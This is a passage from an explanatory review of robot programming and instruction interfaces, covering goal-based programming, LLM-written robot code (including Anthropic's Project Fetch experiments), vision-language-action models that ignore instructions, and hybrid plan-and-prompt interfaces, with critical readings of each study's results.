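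Other mistakes did depend on the notation. Conflicting rules made the robot behave differently from run to run, which is hard to debug. Goals caused trouble because the robot could sense only the room it was in and remembered nothing. To have it clear mail from the porch, a person had to write "I am on the porch and there is no mail in the room". The more natural goal, "there is no mail in the room", was already true when the robot was in the kitchen.

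The software converts high, medium and low priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1. In their timing tests, Ayalew and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.92 for each further step. A high-priority goal seven steps away is then worth 5 × 0.92⁷, or about 2.8, which is less than the 3 for a medium-priority goal within immediate reach. If the robot can reach only one of them, it would favour the medium-priority goal, even though a user might expect high priority to mean "always first".

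Stating goals should help most where a step-by-step program would need many cases. Ayalew and colleagues write that goal-only programming outperformed both blocks and rules when there were many possible arrangements. But their statistical test shows an advantage only over rules, and the supplement's separate comparison for that task, the toy in an unknown room, found no significant differences. Short programs are therefore a stronger argument for goal-only programming than fewer errors.

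Participants were far more confident than their results justified. Those who used rules rated their confidence at 4.3 out of 5 on average, yet about a third of their programs were wrong. They could run each program before submitting it, but one successful run is weak evidence that a program is correct. A program that works from half of the possible starting positions will pass one random trial half the time, but will pass all of five trials only about 3% of the time. Users' preferences are no better a guide to correctness. In an experiment described by Gargioni, 113 people compared pure blocks with a hybrid that showed conditions as a graph. They preferred the hybrid but wrote more correct programs with the blocks.

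### Pointing, and saying how sure one is

Pointing avoids the question of which object a word refers to. In the cup-stacking experiment by White and colleagues, participants selected a marked cup in the camera image and chose "pick", so they never had to describe it. However, users can only point at objects that the camera shows.

A person may still have a good idea where such an object is. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025), in *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, built three interfaces for passing this knowledge on. Their example is a robot that has to put an umbrella in a co-worker's bag without knowing where either is. The user works on a floor plan of the office:

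- In the precision interface, the user marks points and sets a probability for each with a slider.
- In the paint interface, the user paints a heat map that grows brighter the longer the cursor stays in one area.
- In the rank interface, the user marks points and orders them from most to least likely.

The software assigns each marked point to the nearest place where the robot can stop. If the sliders add up to more than 1, it scales them down, so that 0.9 for the shelf and 0.6 for the desk become 0.6 and 0.4. If they add up to less than 1, it leaves them unchanged, so a user who gives the shelf 0.5 and the desk 0.2 has left a 30% chance that the umbrella is somewhere else. For the heat map, the software calculates the probability for each stopping place by dividing the brightness around it by the total brightness.

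Twenty-eight employees of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory used all three methods. Ranking took them 109 seconds on average, compared with 152 for the sliders and 141 for painting. Ranking also scored significantly higher than the sliders (76 against 67) on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Painted maps reproduced the true order of the locations least accurately.

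The inaccuracy did not clearly harm the search. In simulation, the robot needed an average of 31 steps with painted maps, 32 with sliders and 40 with rankings, and none of the differences was significant. Porfirio and colleagues suspect that a blurred map makes the robot look around a whole area, which compensates for a slightly misplaced mark.

Two features of the study limit the conclusion that exact probabilities are not worth the effort. Participants could read the true likelihoods while they worked, so they did not have to estimate them. The simulated robot also always searched locations from most to least likely, so it used only the order of the probabilities. If the umbrella had a 51% chance of being at the far end of the building and a 49% chance of being beside the robot, a planner that also weighed distance would look nearby first. It would need the probabilities themselves to make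 that choice, because a ranking does not show how close they are.

### Code as an instruction

A program can call the same primitives that the graphical tools offer as blocks or nodes. In the programming language Python, clearing the table might take four lines:

```
for item in objects_on("table"):
    if item.kind != "wine glass":
        pick(item)
        place(item, "basket")
```

The second line lets the supervisor exclude only the wine glasses, which a "clear table" button can't do. The supervisor can also reuse the program to clear the sideboard by replacing "table" with "sideboard".

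A programmer can also write an automatic test that runs after every change to the program. For example, the test might set up a simulated table with two bowls and a wine glass, run the program and check that the glass has not moved. A version history records who changed which line and when. If the robot starts chipping bowls on Tuesday, and the history shows that somebody raised the gripping force from 15 to 25 newtons on Monday (illustrative numbers), the supervisor has a possible cause and can restore the old value.

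These benefits depend on somebody being able to read the code. The first line lists the objects only once, so a plate that arrives later stays on the table, whereas the block program would have detected it during the loop. A reader who doesn't know Python will miss this. Even a programmer can't tell from these lines what happens after a failed grasp, since that depends on how somebody else wrote `pick`.

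Language models can now write such programs. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google gave a model a few examples, each pairing an instruction with the code that carries it out. The model then wrote code for new instructions, calling functions for recognising objects and moving the arm. The code could use loops and arithmetic to calculate positions that were not in the examples, but it could only command movements for which the robot already had a function.

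Styrud and colleagues note that when a model writes the whole behaviour in advance, as a tree or as code, the robot needs fewer calls to the model while it runs, and people can check the result before the robot moves. That check is hard for novices, and a person who can't read the program has to judge it largely by what the robot does. In the user study of *SkillComposer* (2026), people with little or no programming experience use plain language to program a robot that prepares a meal and feeds a person. The study compares a system that builds up reusable skills with an ordinary code-writing model, and participants are asked how predictable they found the output.

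### Project Fetch in August 2025

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model helps non-experts program a robot. The company, which develops the Claude models, randomly divided eight of its own researchers and engineers, none with extensive robotics experience, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and its own knowledge. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

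The teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller to get used to the robot. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering it to the ball. In the last phase, the robot was to find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most at the start, when the teams had to connect to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, discarded the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, which probably narrowed the measured gap.

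However, that team was faster at writing the steering program and working out the robot's position. Its steering program was cruder, showing only occasional still images, while the Claude team's streamed video. The Claude team also wrote about nine times as much code, some of it a distraction. One of its members had nearly solved the position problem, but the coordinates came out flipped. The team switched to a colleague's entirely different approach, failed with it, then returned to the first approach and fixed the error.

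Two of the Claude team's mistakes show the limits of exact instructions. The team ordered the robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table stood less than five metres away. The robot followed the program, and an organiser had to grab it and switch it off. Later, the team trained its ball detector on green balls because its own ball was green. The detector worked in testing but at first failed on the artificial grass, which was also green. By the end of the day, the robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not bring it back.

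Members of both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software library, though Anthropic did not give them one. The team without Claude also asked 44% more questions in its conversations, while members of the other team mostly worked alone, each with their own copy of the model.

The result comes from two teams on a single day. Anthropic tested its own product on employees who use it daily, so one team had to work without a familiar tool. The company expects a smaller difference among people less used to AI.

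### The follow-up of June 2026

In the first experiment, people decided what to do with Claude's code. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher connected a laptop to the robot, typed the initial prompt, approved the model's commands and allowed it to start each new task. The model went through the tasks three times.

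| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that all completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five timed tasks | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball autonomously | No | No | No |

On the four shared tasks, the model was almost 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and almost 38 times as fast as the team without Claude. Much of its code worked on the first attempt. It used an outdated method for recognising the ball but was able to work around the problem. This probably explains why one of the three attempts at that task took much longer than the others.

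The speed comparison covers only tasks that at least one human team finished. It leaves out the physical controller and the time a person would need to fetch the ball with the program the model wrote. Connecting to sensors and writing a steering program are largely software work, for which the model had plenty of training.

The model again failed to fetch the ball. It could place the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but with poor control. The operator has to watch a rolling ball and correct for its movement continually. People managed this by hand after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models could also do this with more time and supporting software, but they have not shown this.

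### What a person can still inspect

When the model writes and runs the code, the supervisor can still inspect the prompt, the commands, the program and the robot's behaviour, but the first obstacle is time. If a careful reader manages ten lines a minute, the 1,045 lines from Opus 4.7 would take about an hour and three quarters to read, while the model took 12 minutes to complete the five tasks. Bainbridge raised the same problem of checking a computer that decides faster than a person can follow. At the same reading speed, the Claude team's 10,309 lines would have taken 17 hours, so the newer model's shorter programs help the reader considerably.

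Approving commands is quicker but shows the person less. It corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer acts only if the person agrees. A single command can start an entire program, so a person who approves it also approves every movement in that program, including those they haven't read.

Reading the code would not have been enough to prevent the two mistakes of 2025 either. A reader could multiply the speed by the duration and get five metres, but would also have to see the table to recognise the mistake. The code might show that the detector searched for green, but only somebody who knew about the grass would object. Automatic critics of generated programs have the same difficulty unless they receive information about the room.

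The people doing the inspecting may also be losing practice. Six months after Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code, some members of the team without Claude told the company that their coding skills felt less sharp than before.

A limit set outside the generated program does not depend on anyone reading the program correctly. For example, if the robot's controller had stopped it after one metre unless it received a new order, the mistaken command would have moved the robot one metre towards the other team's table instead of five.

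## Giving instructions in natural language

People can type or speak a sentence in seconds, without training. But a sentence omits much of what a block program or a Python script would specify, so software has to fill in the missing details. The software can do this in a plan that people can read, or inside a neural network, in which case people see only the resulting movement.

### Two routes from a sentence to a movement

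One approach is to have a language model choose among primitives. SayCan, demonstrated in 2022 by Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google, made two estimates for every primitive on a fixed list. A language model rated how useful the primitive would be as the next step, and a second model estimated how likely the robot was to succeed with it from its current position. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, ran the primitive with the highest product, and repeated the process until the best choice was to stop.

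Suppose the robot is in the hall when somebody asks it to clear the table. With illustrative numbers, "Pick up the bowl" scores 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.05 for feasibility, because no bowl is within reach, and multiplying the two scores gives 0.03. "Go to the table" scores 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for feasibility, which gives 0.27. The robot goes to the table first because that action has the higher product.

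Newer systems often have the language model write all the steps at once. *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated home in which a user types "Move the egg to the counter top". The screen then lists three steps: pick up the egg, go to the counter, place the egg on it. If the model has chosen the wrong egg, the user can see this before the robot moves.

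The other route uses a vision-language-action model, which turns the instruction into movement without writing a plan first. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is one of the most frequently tested of these models. On the robot arm used in *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), it computed 15 steps of movement in about 80 milliseconds.

| | Language model chooses primitives | Vision-language-action model |
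|---|---|---|
| What a person can read before the robot moves | A list of actions and objects | Only the original sentence |
| When a wrong choice of object shows | In the plan | When the arm reaches for the object |
| What the robot can do | Only what the listed primitives allow | Movements that nobody has named, if training has prepared it for them |

Hierarchical systems put a planner above the model that moves the arm. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a rewording of the request reaches the planner but not that model. People can read the plan, but it shows only how the planner interpreted the request. The arm may reach for the blue bowl even when the plan is "pick up the green bowl".

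### "Move the object left"

The instruction "move the object left" doesn't specify which object to move, whose left is meant, how far to move it, or what the robot must not disturb. For example, if there are three objects on the table, two possible meanings of "left" and three possible distances (5, 10 or 20 cm), the first three ambiguities alone allow 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 readings.

An instruction can leave unclear which object the user means. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the robot-control model π0.5 in 100 simulated scenes with several objects each, using instructions that referred only to an "object". The robot reached for something in every scene and lifted something in 66. The model had no way to ask which object was meant. Pronouns cause the same difficulty in systems that use a planner, because "it" might refer to the object in the robot's gripper or the one the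 user mentioned last.

If the supervisor faces the robot across the table, the supervisor's left is the robot's right. Zhao and colleagues define all such words from the robot's side, which removes the ambiguity in their test but not for a user who doesn't know the rule. Even with the rule fixed, the four models they tested did poorly with spatial words. The models had to pick out one of two objects of the same kind by its position relative to a third, such as the cup to the left of the plate. They reached the correct object in 36 to 51 of 100 runs, while a robot that always reached for one of the two at random would be right in about 50.

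The planner of Stoyanchev and colleagues has no action for moving an object a given distance. A user can ask for the egg to be moved 10 cm further left, but the planner has to specify a piece of furniture or a container as the destination. Its "MoveLeft" action moves the robot, not the object, and takes no distance.

Speakers rarely mention what must not be disturbed, because they expect the listener to notice it. A person told to move a bowl to the left would stop short of a wine glass standing there, or move the glass first. Adding "without touching the glass" to a robot's instruction protects the glass but not the candle behind it. As with generated code, a limit set outside the instruction, such as an area the robot's arm may not enter, can protect both.

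### Distill: removing what people did not mean

People can avoid some of this ambiguity by dictating every step, but then they often specify steps they don't care about. For example, a nurse might tell a hospital robot to fetch medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the hallway and follows the instructions literally, it will go on to the empty room before turning back.

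Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, designed an interface that removes such surplus detail in five phases:

1. The user describes the task in ordinary language.
2. The user builds it again as a series of steps, by dragging actions onto a timeline.
3. The software removes every step that a later one implies. Delivering medication, for instance, implies fetching it and finding the patient. The user can restore steps or remove more.
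4. For each remaining step, the user decides whether the robot must perform exactly this action or only achieve its result.
5. The user groups the steps that may happen in any order, then puts the groups in sequence.

Li and Porfirio first tried language models for the third phase, but these often gave unreliable results, so they used a conventional planning algorithm instead. They recruited 61 people online. Thirty received a fixed task of making sure the patient had ibuprofen and the doctor had an X-ray file. The other 31 chose their own tasks in the same simulated hospital. Li and Porfirio then computed how many steps the robot would need to carry out each version of the commands, first with the items in their original places and then with them in new ones.

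| Average number of steps | User's own version | After the software's filter | After the user's changes | After phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task: steps in the command | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Fixed task: robot's steps | 22.3 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 19.1 |
| Fixed task: robot's steps, items moved | 25.1 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| Own task: steps in the command | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Own task: robot's steps | 10.7 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
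| Own task: robot's steps, items moved | 11.5 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

The filter roughly halved the number of commands but reduced the robot's work much less, because the robot still had to fetch and carry everything. For people's own tasks in the original hospital, no single phase made a statistically significant difference to the robot's work. The savings were clearer once items had moved, because an instruction to visit a particular room then became a detour.

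Shorter commands were not necessarily correct. In the fixed task, seven of the 28 people with usable data gave commands that failed to achieve both results. The later phases did not change that, because removing steps can't supply a missing one. The table's fixed-task rows exclude these seven people.

Li and Porfirio take the small difference between the filtered and the user-corrected lengths as a sign of high agreement with the software. But steps that users restored and steps they removed offset each other in the average. Among people with their own tasks, only 43% accepted the filter's result unchanged. Forty percent restored at least one step, and 30% removed at least one that the software had kept. Some of the restored steps may have mattered. For example, a person who writes "go to the laundry room, take the mop" may want that particular mop.

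Ordering words were an unreliable guide too. The fixed task set no order, yet 77% of its participants used words such as "then" or "after", compared with 23% of those who chose their own task. One participant wanted the patient served first, but another said the order made no difference because the pharmacy and the nurses' station were close together. "Then" can therefore express a requirement or just be part of how someone describes the task, and phase 5 is for asking which was meant.

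Nobody in the study saw a robot carry out the resulting plan, and two participants said they would have liked to. For participants' own tasks, Li and Porfirio could measure how long the plans were but had no independent record of what each person wanted.

### New orders in the middle of a task

Distill collects the whole order in advance, but people also change their minds while they watch the robot work. Stoyanchev and colleagues collected 484 typed utterances addressed to their simulated home robot, including interruptions and corrections. The users were four of the paper's co-authors, who directed the robot through jobs such as making coffee and washing dishes. The robot paused after every action so they could intervene. A language model translated each utterance into a plan, and the users replaced the plan when it was wrong, about a fifth of the time.

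The team then tested two smaller models, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and the open model Qwen3-4B, on the collection. They avoided very large models because the robot has to interpret every utterance quickly. Each prompt contained the ten utterances from the collection most similar to the one being tested, with their correct plans. An answer counted as correct only if every action and object matched.

| When the user typed the utterance | Utterances | gpt-5-mini correct | Qwen3-4B correct |
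|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, before any action | 74 | 57.5% | 61.6% |
| After a plan had finished successfully | 246 | 74.2% | 71.3% |
| After a plan had ended in failure | 37 | 78.4% | 59.5% |
| Before the first step of a new plan, usually to correct it | 50 | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| In mid-plan, after a successful step | 39 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| In mid-plan, after a failed step | 38 | 42.4% | 30.3% |

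Overall, gpt-5-mini got 67% right and Qwen3-4B 61%. Both did worst when a plan was under way, which is when a misunderstanding is hardest to undo. In one exchange, the robot was already holding an egg when the user typed "actually take it to the pot". The model correctly identified "it" as the egg, but its plan had the robot pick the egg up again.

Much of the difficulty was apparently in keeping track of the old plan, perhaps more than in understanding the user's words. If a user interrupts coffee-making to have a dirty cup washed, the new plan has to include the washing and then the rest of the coffee-making. The models could write a single "continue" instruction for the rest, and ordinary software expanded it into steps. Without this shortcut, accuracy on interruptions after a successful step fell from 50% to 24% for gpt-5-mini and 21% for Qwen3-4B.

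The scoring was so strict that picking up the second potato instead of the first counted as an error, even if the user would have been happy with either. When the researchers included the correct answer among the examples, gpt-5-mini still matched it only 88% of the time. The percentages are therefore better for comparing categories than for predicting how often a household robot would do something its owner didn't want. Ordinary users may also phrase instructions in ways that are harder to interpret, because they haven't first learned the robot's command language as these four had.

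### Changing the words and keeping the scene

A reader can find the misunderstanding in a wrong plan, while with a vision-language-action model, researchers have to infer from the robot's movement whether the instruction had any effect. Many of them test this on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which current models succeed almost every time.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions given to ten models. Success rates fell by 25 percentage points on average, less than under most of the other changes they tested, such as shifting the camera. To check whether the models understood the paraphrases, the team removed the instruction altogether. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, still did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking out an object. When the team changed the goal, for instance from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene,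 success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep fetching the original object.

Later models handle reworded instructions better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions. But rewording wouldn't affect a robot that ignores its instructions either, so this score can't establish that a model follows them. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), for example, π0.5 scores 95.8 under changes labelled "Language" but 0.8 under changes labelled "Task".

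Fang and colleagues built a larger test of changed goals. They kept LIBERO's scenes but gave the robots new tasks that were possible in those scenes, then counted how often each robot completed the new task and how often it completed the one it had practised there.

| Model | Completed the instructed task | Completed the practised task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
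| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The robots failed partly because the new tasks were harder. But when Fang and colleagues removed the practised object from one group of scenes, average success on the same new instructions doubled from 20% to 40%, so the robots had also been failing because they reached for the familiar object instead. The same problem appeared on a real arm with three identical white cups in a row. Fang and colleagues had trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one for each of the others. The robot touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when told to take the left one, and 30% when told to take the right one.

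The training data explain much of this. If a scene nearly always comes with the same task, a model can learn the task from the image and gains little from the instruction. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in training datasets were linguistically unique. *Leap-VLA* notes that these models train only on successful demonstrations, so their training data contain no instructions they should refuse.

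One remedy works without retraining the original model. Fang and colleagues compute the movement twice, with the sentence and without it, and exaggerate the difference:

movement = without + ω × (with − without)

Suppose, for illustration, that the arm would move 4 cm towards the familiar cup without the instruction and 2 cm with it. At ω = 1.5, the setting used for π0.5, it moves 4 + 1.5 × (2 − 4) = 1 cm. This method raised π0.5's success on the changed tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% when a separately trained model predicted the movement without the instruction. The method amplifies the instruction's effect, so it doesn't help if the instruction has no effect.

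Better training scenes seem to matter more. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on scenes in which several objects were equally easy to pick up and only the instruction identified the right one. When they then named a different object in an unchanged scene, the robot reached it 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the original object. This is strong evidence that these models can follow words, at least to some extent. But when the instruction named something that wasn't there, the robot still reached for an object in 99 of 100 scenes.

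### Why a correct run does not prove that the robot followed the instruction

Fang and colleagues also ran the ordinary LIBERO tasks with and without the sentence. In the group of tasks about picking out objects, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.4% of the time with the sentence and 98.2% without it, so a single success is almost no evidence that the robot is using the sentence. If a supervisor starts out thinking the robot is equally likely to be using the sentence or ignoring it, one successful run raises the probability that it is using the sentence from 50% to 98.4 / (98.4 + 98.2), or 50.05%.

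In another group of tasks, the scene stays fixed and mostly only the sentence indicates the task. The same model succeeded at these tasks 97.9% of the time with the sentence and 10.0% without it. One success here raises the probability to 97.9 / (97.9 + 10.0), or about 91%.

Fei and colleagues, by contrast, report a marked drop only in the group of long tasks. However, *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results that agree with those of Fang and colleagues. It replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and a modified π0 still succeeded in 69.4% of the long tasks but only 5.4% of those with a fixed scene.

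A household robot could appear to follow instructions in the same way. If its owner asks for the blue bowl every evening, the robot could take the right bowl for months while ignoring what anyone says. The owner would find out only when a guest needs the green one. A quicker test is to leave the table as it is and ask for a different object.

When an instruction changes, the robot has to change its behaviour in the right way. When *DeRail* (2026) altered the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT carried on almost as before, while LingBot-VA confidently grasped an object that belonged to a different task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes models that react to language by selecting a familiar movement that no longer fits the request.

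### Several people and robots in one home

When there is more than one robot in the room, "move the object left" also doesn't specify which one should do it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, studied how people might coordinate several household robots by speech alone. No existing robot could hold such conversations reliably enough, so people played the robots in virtual reality. In each of 13 sessions, four participants tidied an apartment together, one playing the human, two playing robots with an arm and one playing a cleaning robot. Only the human could reach the high shelf or move the sofa, and only the cleaning robot fitted under the furniture.

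Liu and colleagues recorded who led each conversation about dividing up the work. They classed a session as led by one side if that side led more than two thirds of these conversations.

| Who led | Sessions | Sessions that finished every job |
|---|---|---|
| The robots | 5 | 5 |
| Shared | 5 | 4 |
| The human | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that leadership by a robot may improve the work. But the players controlling the robots could see a list of the remaining jobs and the human player could not, so the robots may have led well because they had this information. Thirteen sessions is also a very small sample. The robots dominated less than the totals suggest, because the human led 54 of the 123 conversations (44%), while an equal share among four players would have been 25%.

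In the interviews, many participants said they wanted to assign the tasks themselves, while others preferred to work them out in discussion. One was content to leave the details to the robots "as long as I make the final decision". Another proposed a "master robot" that would take the person's general request, divide it among the other robots and report back. This would shorten the person's instructions, but if the master robot misunderstood the request, the error would spread to all the others.

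Every session had only one human, so the study did not test who may give orders when several people live together. A parent may say "clear the table" while a child says "leave my glass". The robot could obey the latest order, the person with the higher rank, or whichever order requires it to do less. But the latest order may come from a visitor, and a ranking requires the robot to recognise who is speaking. One participant raised the more basic problem that a robot might mistake a conversation between people for a command. For example, "You could move that to the left" might be addressed to the robot or to another person.

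## Combining language, plan views and code in one interface

Many interfaces combine language with plans or code because an instruction is quicker to give as a sentence but easier to check as a plan or program. The supervisor types or speaks the instruction, a language model turns it into a plan or code, and the supervisor reads and corrects the result. The interface then holds several versions of the same instruction, which can be inconsistent with each other.

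### When two versions of an order disagree

Suppose a supervisor types "clear the table", reads the plan on the screen and deletes the step for the wine glass. The prompt box still contains "clear the table", which no longer matches the plan. The designer has to decide which version is authoritative, meaning which one the robot follows. The authoritative version is usually the lowest layer that the supervisor can edit, because the system generates everything below it automatically.

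The designer also has to decide whether an edit to the plan should update the original instruction. If the software changes the sentence to "clear the table except for the wine glass", the supervisor can reuse it later. Otherwise, running the original sentence again puts the glass back into the plan.

A new prompt raises a similar problem. When the supervisor adds "put the bowls in first", the software can rewrite the whole plan or change only the affected steps. Rewriting the whole plan may undo the supervisor's edit and bring back the wine glass. Changing only the affected steps preserves the edit, but the old and new steps may conflict. For example, a new step may need the right arm while an old one still has it holding a plate.

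*Cocobo* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents each order to a robot as code, a flowchart and a written explanation. The wheeled robot can drive to places, speak, ask questions and detect people. The user describes a service in a chat and confirms a list of requirements, and GPT-4 then produces all three versions. The robot follows the code, but users can rearrange the flowchart and press "Sync Change" to have the model write matching code. A new chat message regenerates both the code and the flowchart.

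A language model translates code into a flowchart and the flowchart back into code. When a user moves a box in the flowchart, the model may also change other parts of the code. A block editor avoids this risk because it uses fixed rules to convert blocks into commands.

Sixteen people with limited programming experience each wrote three programs with Cocobo. All of them finished, ten within the time allowed, and they gave the system 72.3 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale. The study didn't test a version without the flowchart, so the flowchart's effect on that score is unknown. Twelve participants found the flowchart intuitive. One preferred to use it for inserting a single action and the chat for changing the overall sequence. Another complained after an update, "I'm not sure where it made changes". Unless the software marks what changed, users have to reread the whole flowchart after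 every message.

*Alchemist* (Karli, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lets users edit the generated code directly, in a workspace that also contains a chat and a 3D preview. Karli and colleagues tried it out with ten people, from novice scientists to robotics experts. Direct editing suits the experts because no model rewrites their corrections.

*Forgetful Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study, explains why the preview is useful. It found that robot programs written by GPT-3.5, Bard and LLaMA failed mainly because the models didn't use all the information in the prompt. Rereading the prompt doesn't reveal such a mistake, because the prompt contains the information that the program is missing. The user has to look at the code or the simulated robot, and this is still true with current models, although they are much better at programming.

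### From a prompt to two moving arms

*SHRIMP* lets people work on a plan at two levels of detail before two real robot arms carry it out. The process has six steps:

1. A camera locates the objects on the table, and the software places copies of them in a digital twin, a simulated version of the arms and the table.
2. The user types a request.
3. GPT-5.1 receives the request, the objects' positions, the robot's configuration and a list of primitives, and writes a plan. This can take up to a minute and a half.
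4. The software checks the plan and repairs three kinds of error. If a grasp is too far from its object, it substitutes the position from the camera. If the two arms would come too close to each other, it moves one back. If an arm would hit something on the way, it raises the path.
5. The user watches the plan in simulation, all at once or step by step, and can revise it with a new prompt, by adding or reordering primitives, or by changing their parameters. A "Task History" keeps every version, so the user can return to an earlier one.
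6. When the user is satisfied, the real arms execute the plan.

The plan is authoritative, and the paper describes no step that updates the sentence to match a manual edit. A user who corrects the cup's position by hand and then types a new request about the spoon should therefore check the cup again. The history lets the user recover the old plan but not merge it with the new one.

High-level primitives, such as "pick and place", consist of low-level ones, such as "move to pose" and "grasp". One participant asked the robot to put two cups and a bowl in a large bin. The high-level plan has four lines: the first moves both arms to their home position, and the other three each pick and place one object. A reader can see at a glance that the bowl goes in last. The three pick-and-place lines expand into 26 low-level primitives, most of which are movements that each use seven numbers to specify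 position and orientation.

Those numbers show that the robot releases all three objects at almost the same point, but not whether the second cup will land on the first and roll out of the bin. The simulation can show this because it models how objects fall and collide.

### What the 35 participants gained from the plan

*SHRIMP* compares three versions of its interface in a test with 35 people. The full version showed both levels of the plan and allowed editing. The view-only version showed just the high-level primitives, with the arm and object for each. The third version hid the plan, so people could only watch the simulation and type new prompts. Each participant used all three versions, in varying order, for one task: setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing a table. They had up to ten minutes to plan each time.

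Participants felt more in control with the full version than without a visible plan (3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale, p = 0.007). They also found the robot more transparent (4.77 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.026). However, they reported a higher workload with the full version than with the view-only version (38 against 30 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, p = 0.002).

The results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that people need to interact with the high-level plan as well as see it. On control and transparency, the view-only version did not differ significantly from either of the other versions, so it may have provided part of the benefit. The full version added editing, low-level primitives and step-by-step playback together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

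Feeling in control is also different from catching errors, and the study did not count how many errors people caught. Its closest measure was how many of three subtasks the robot completed. This did not differ significantly between the versions, even though people revised their plans 6.9 times on average with the full version and 3.7 times without a visible plan.

Some of the extra work was unnecessary. The workload difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task. The participant with the bin preferred the view-only version because the positions were already right. In harder tasks, people did not always use the layer that would have helped. Eight participants put measurements into their prompts, such as "three inches to the left" for moving a bowl, and some kept rewording a request when changing one number would have been quicker.

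Rewording also had side effects. Six people noticed that similar prompts could produce different plans. Twenty-one of the 35 had at some point tested parts of a task separately and then combined them in a final prompt, but the model regenerated the tested parts along with everything else.

### Counting the errors that people catch

Valadez, Avina and Signer (2026) counted errors in their study of an interface for 3D city models, *A Hybrid GUI-LLM Interface Paradigm for 3D Scene Customisation*. Twelve people changed scenes, for example by colouring all schools blue, using a graphical interface, typed prompts or both. With prompts alone, people could see the settings a language model had chosen but could correct them only with another prompt.

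The model's settings needed correction in 33 of 48 cases. Participants corrected 27 of these (82%), which raised the number of correct results from 15 to 42. Usually the model had left out a required setting, and participants saw that it was missing before they ran the command.

People who had started with a graphical or combined interface caught 93% of the errors, compared with 54% for those who had started with prompts. Setting the options by hand may have helped them notice when one was missing. But with only 12 participants, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

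Prompts alone were fastest, at 135 seconds per task, compared with 165 for the combination and 202 for the graphical interface. Ten of the 12 participants felt most in control with the graphical interface, and only four correctly named the fastest method. When free to choose, ten used the combination, typically starting with a prompt and adjusting the result by hand. Extra layers can therefore slow people down and still be worth having when the model makes many mistakes. A robot's supervisor may catch a smaller share of mistakes, since a badly placed grasp is harder to see than a missing colour.

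### Drawing the order while the person speaks

A spoken order leaves nothing on a screen to check. *GenComUI* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of how people deal with this. Eight participants took spoken orders from a researcher playing their manager, with a map and coloured pens at hand. All eight drew on the map, using arrows for routes and numbers for the sequence, then pointed at the drawing as they repeated the order.

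As the user speaks, new steps fade in on a map of the office on the robot's touchscreen, and deleted ones fade out. The robot then reads the whole task aloud while highlighting each step. After the user confirms, a language model writes the program. Users can change the drawing only by speaking, and three participants asked to be able to edit it by touch.

The model translates the task description into a drawing and, separately, into code. A correct drawing therefore shows that the robot has the right task description, but not that the code matches it. To check the code, the user has to test it on the robot.

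Twenty people used this system and a voice-only version that came with a paper map. Everybody completed every task with both. The median time was 6 minutes 47 seconds with the drawings and 5 minutes 26 seconds without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median number of exchanges was 11 with both systems.

Nineteen of the 20 nevertheless preferred the drawings, and the median usability score rose from 63.75 to 73.75. Participants also rated the system with drawings as faster to respond. According to the paper's introduction, the drawings significantly improved efficiency and accuracy, but the logs show neither. Participants said they noticed misunderstandings immediately with the drawings, whereas with voice alone some problems appeared only when the robot ran the program. Noticing them earlier would be a benefit even if the whole exchange took longer. Counting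 the misunderstandings caught before the test run would have shown the size of that benefit.

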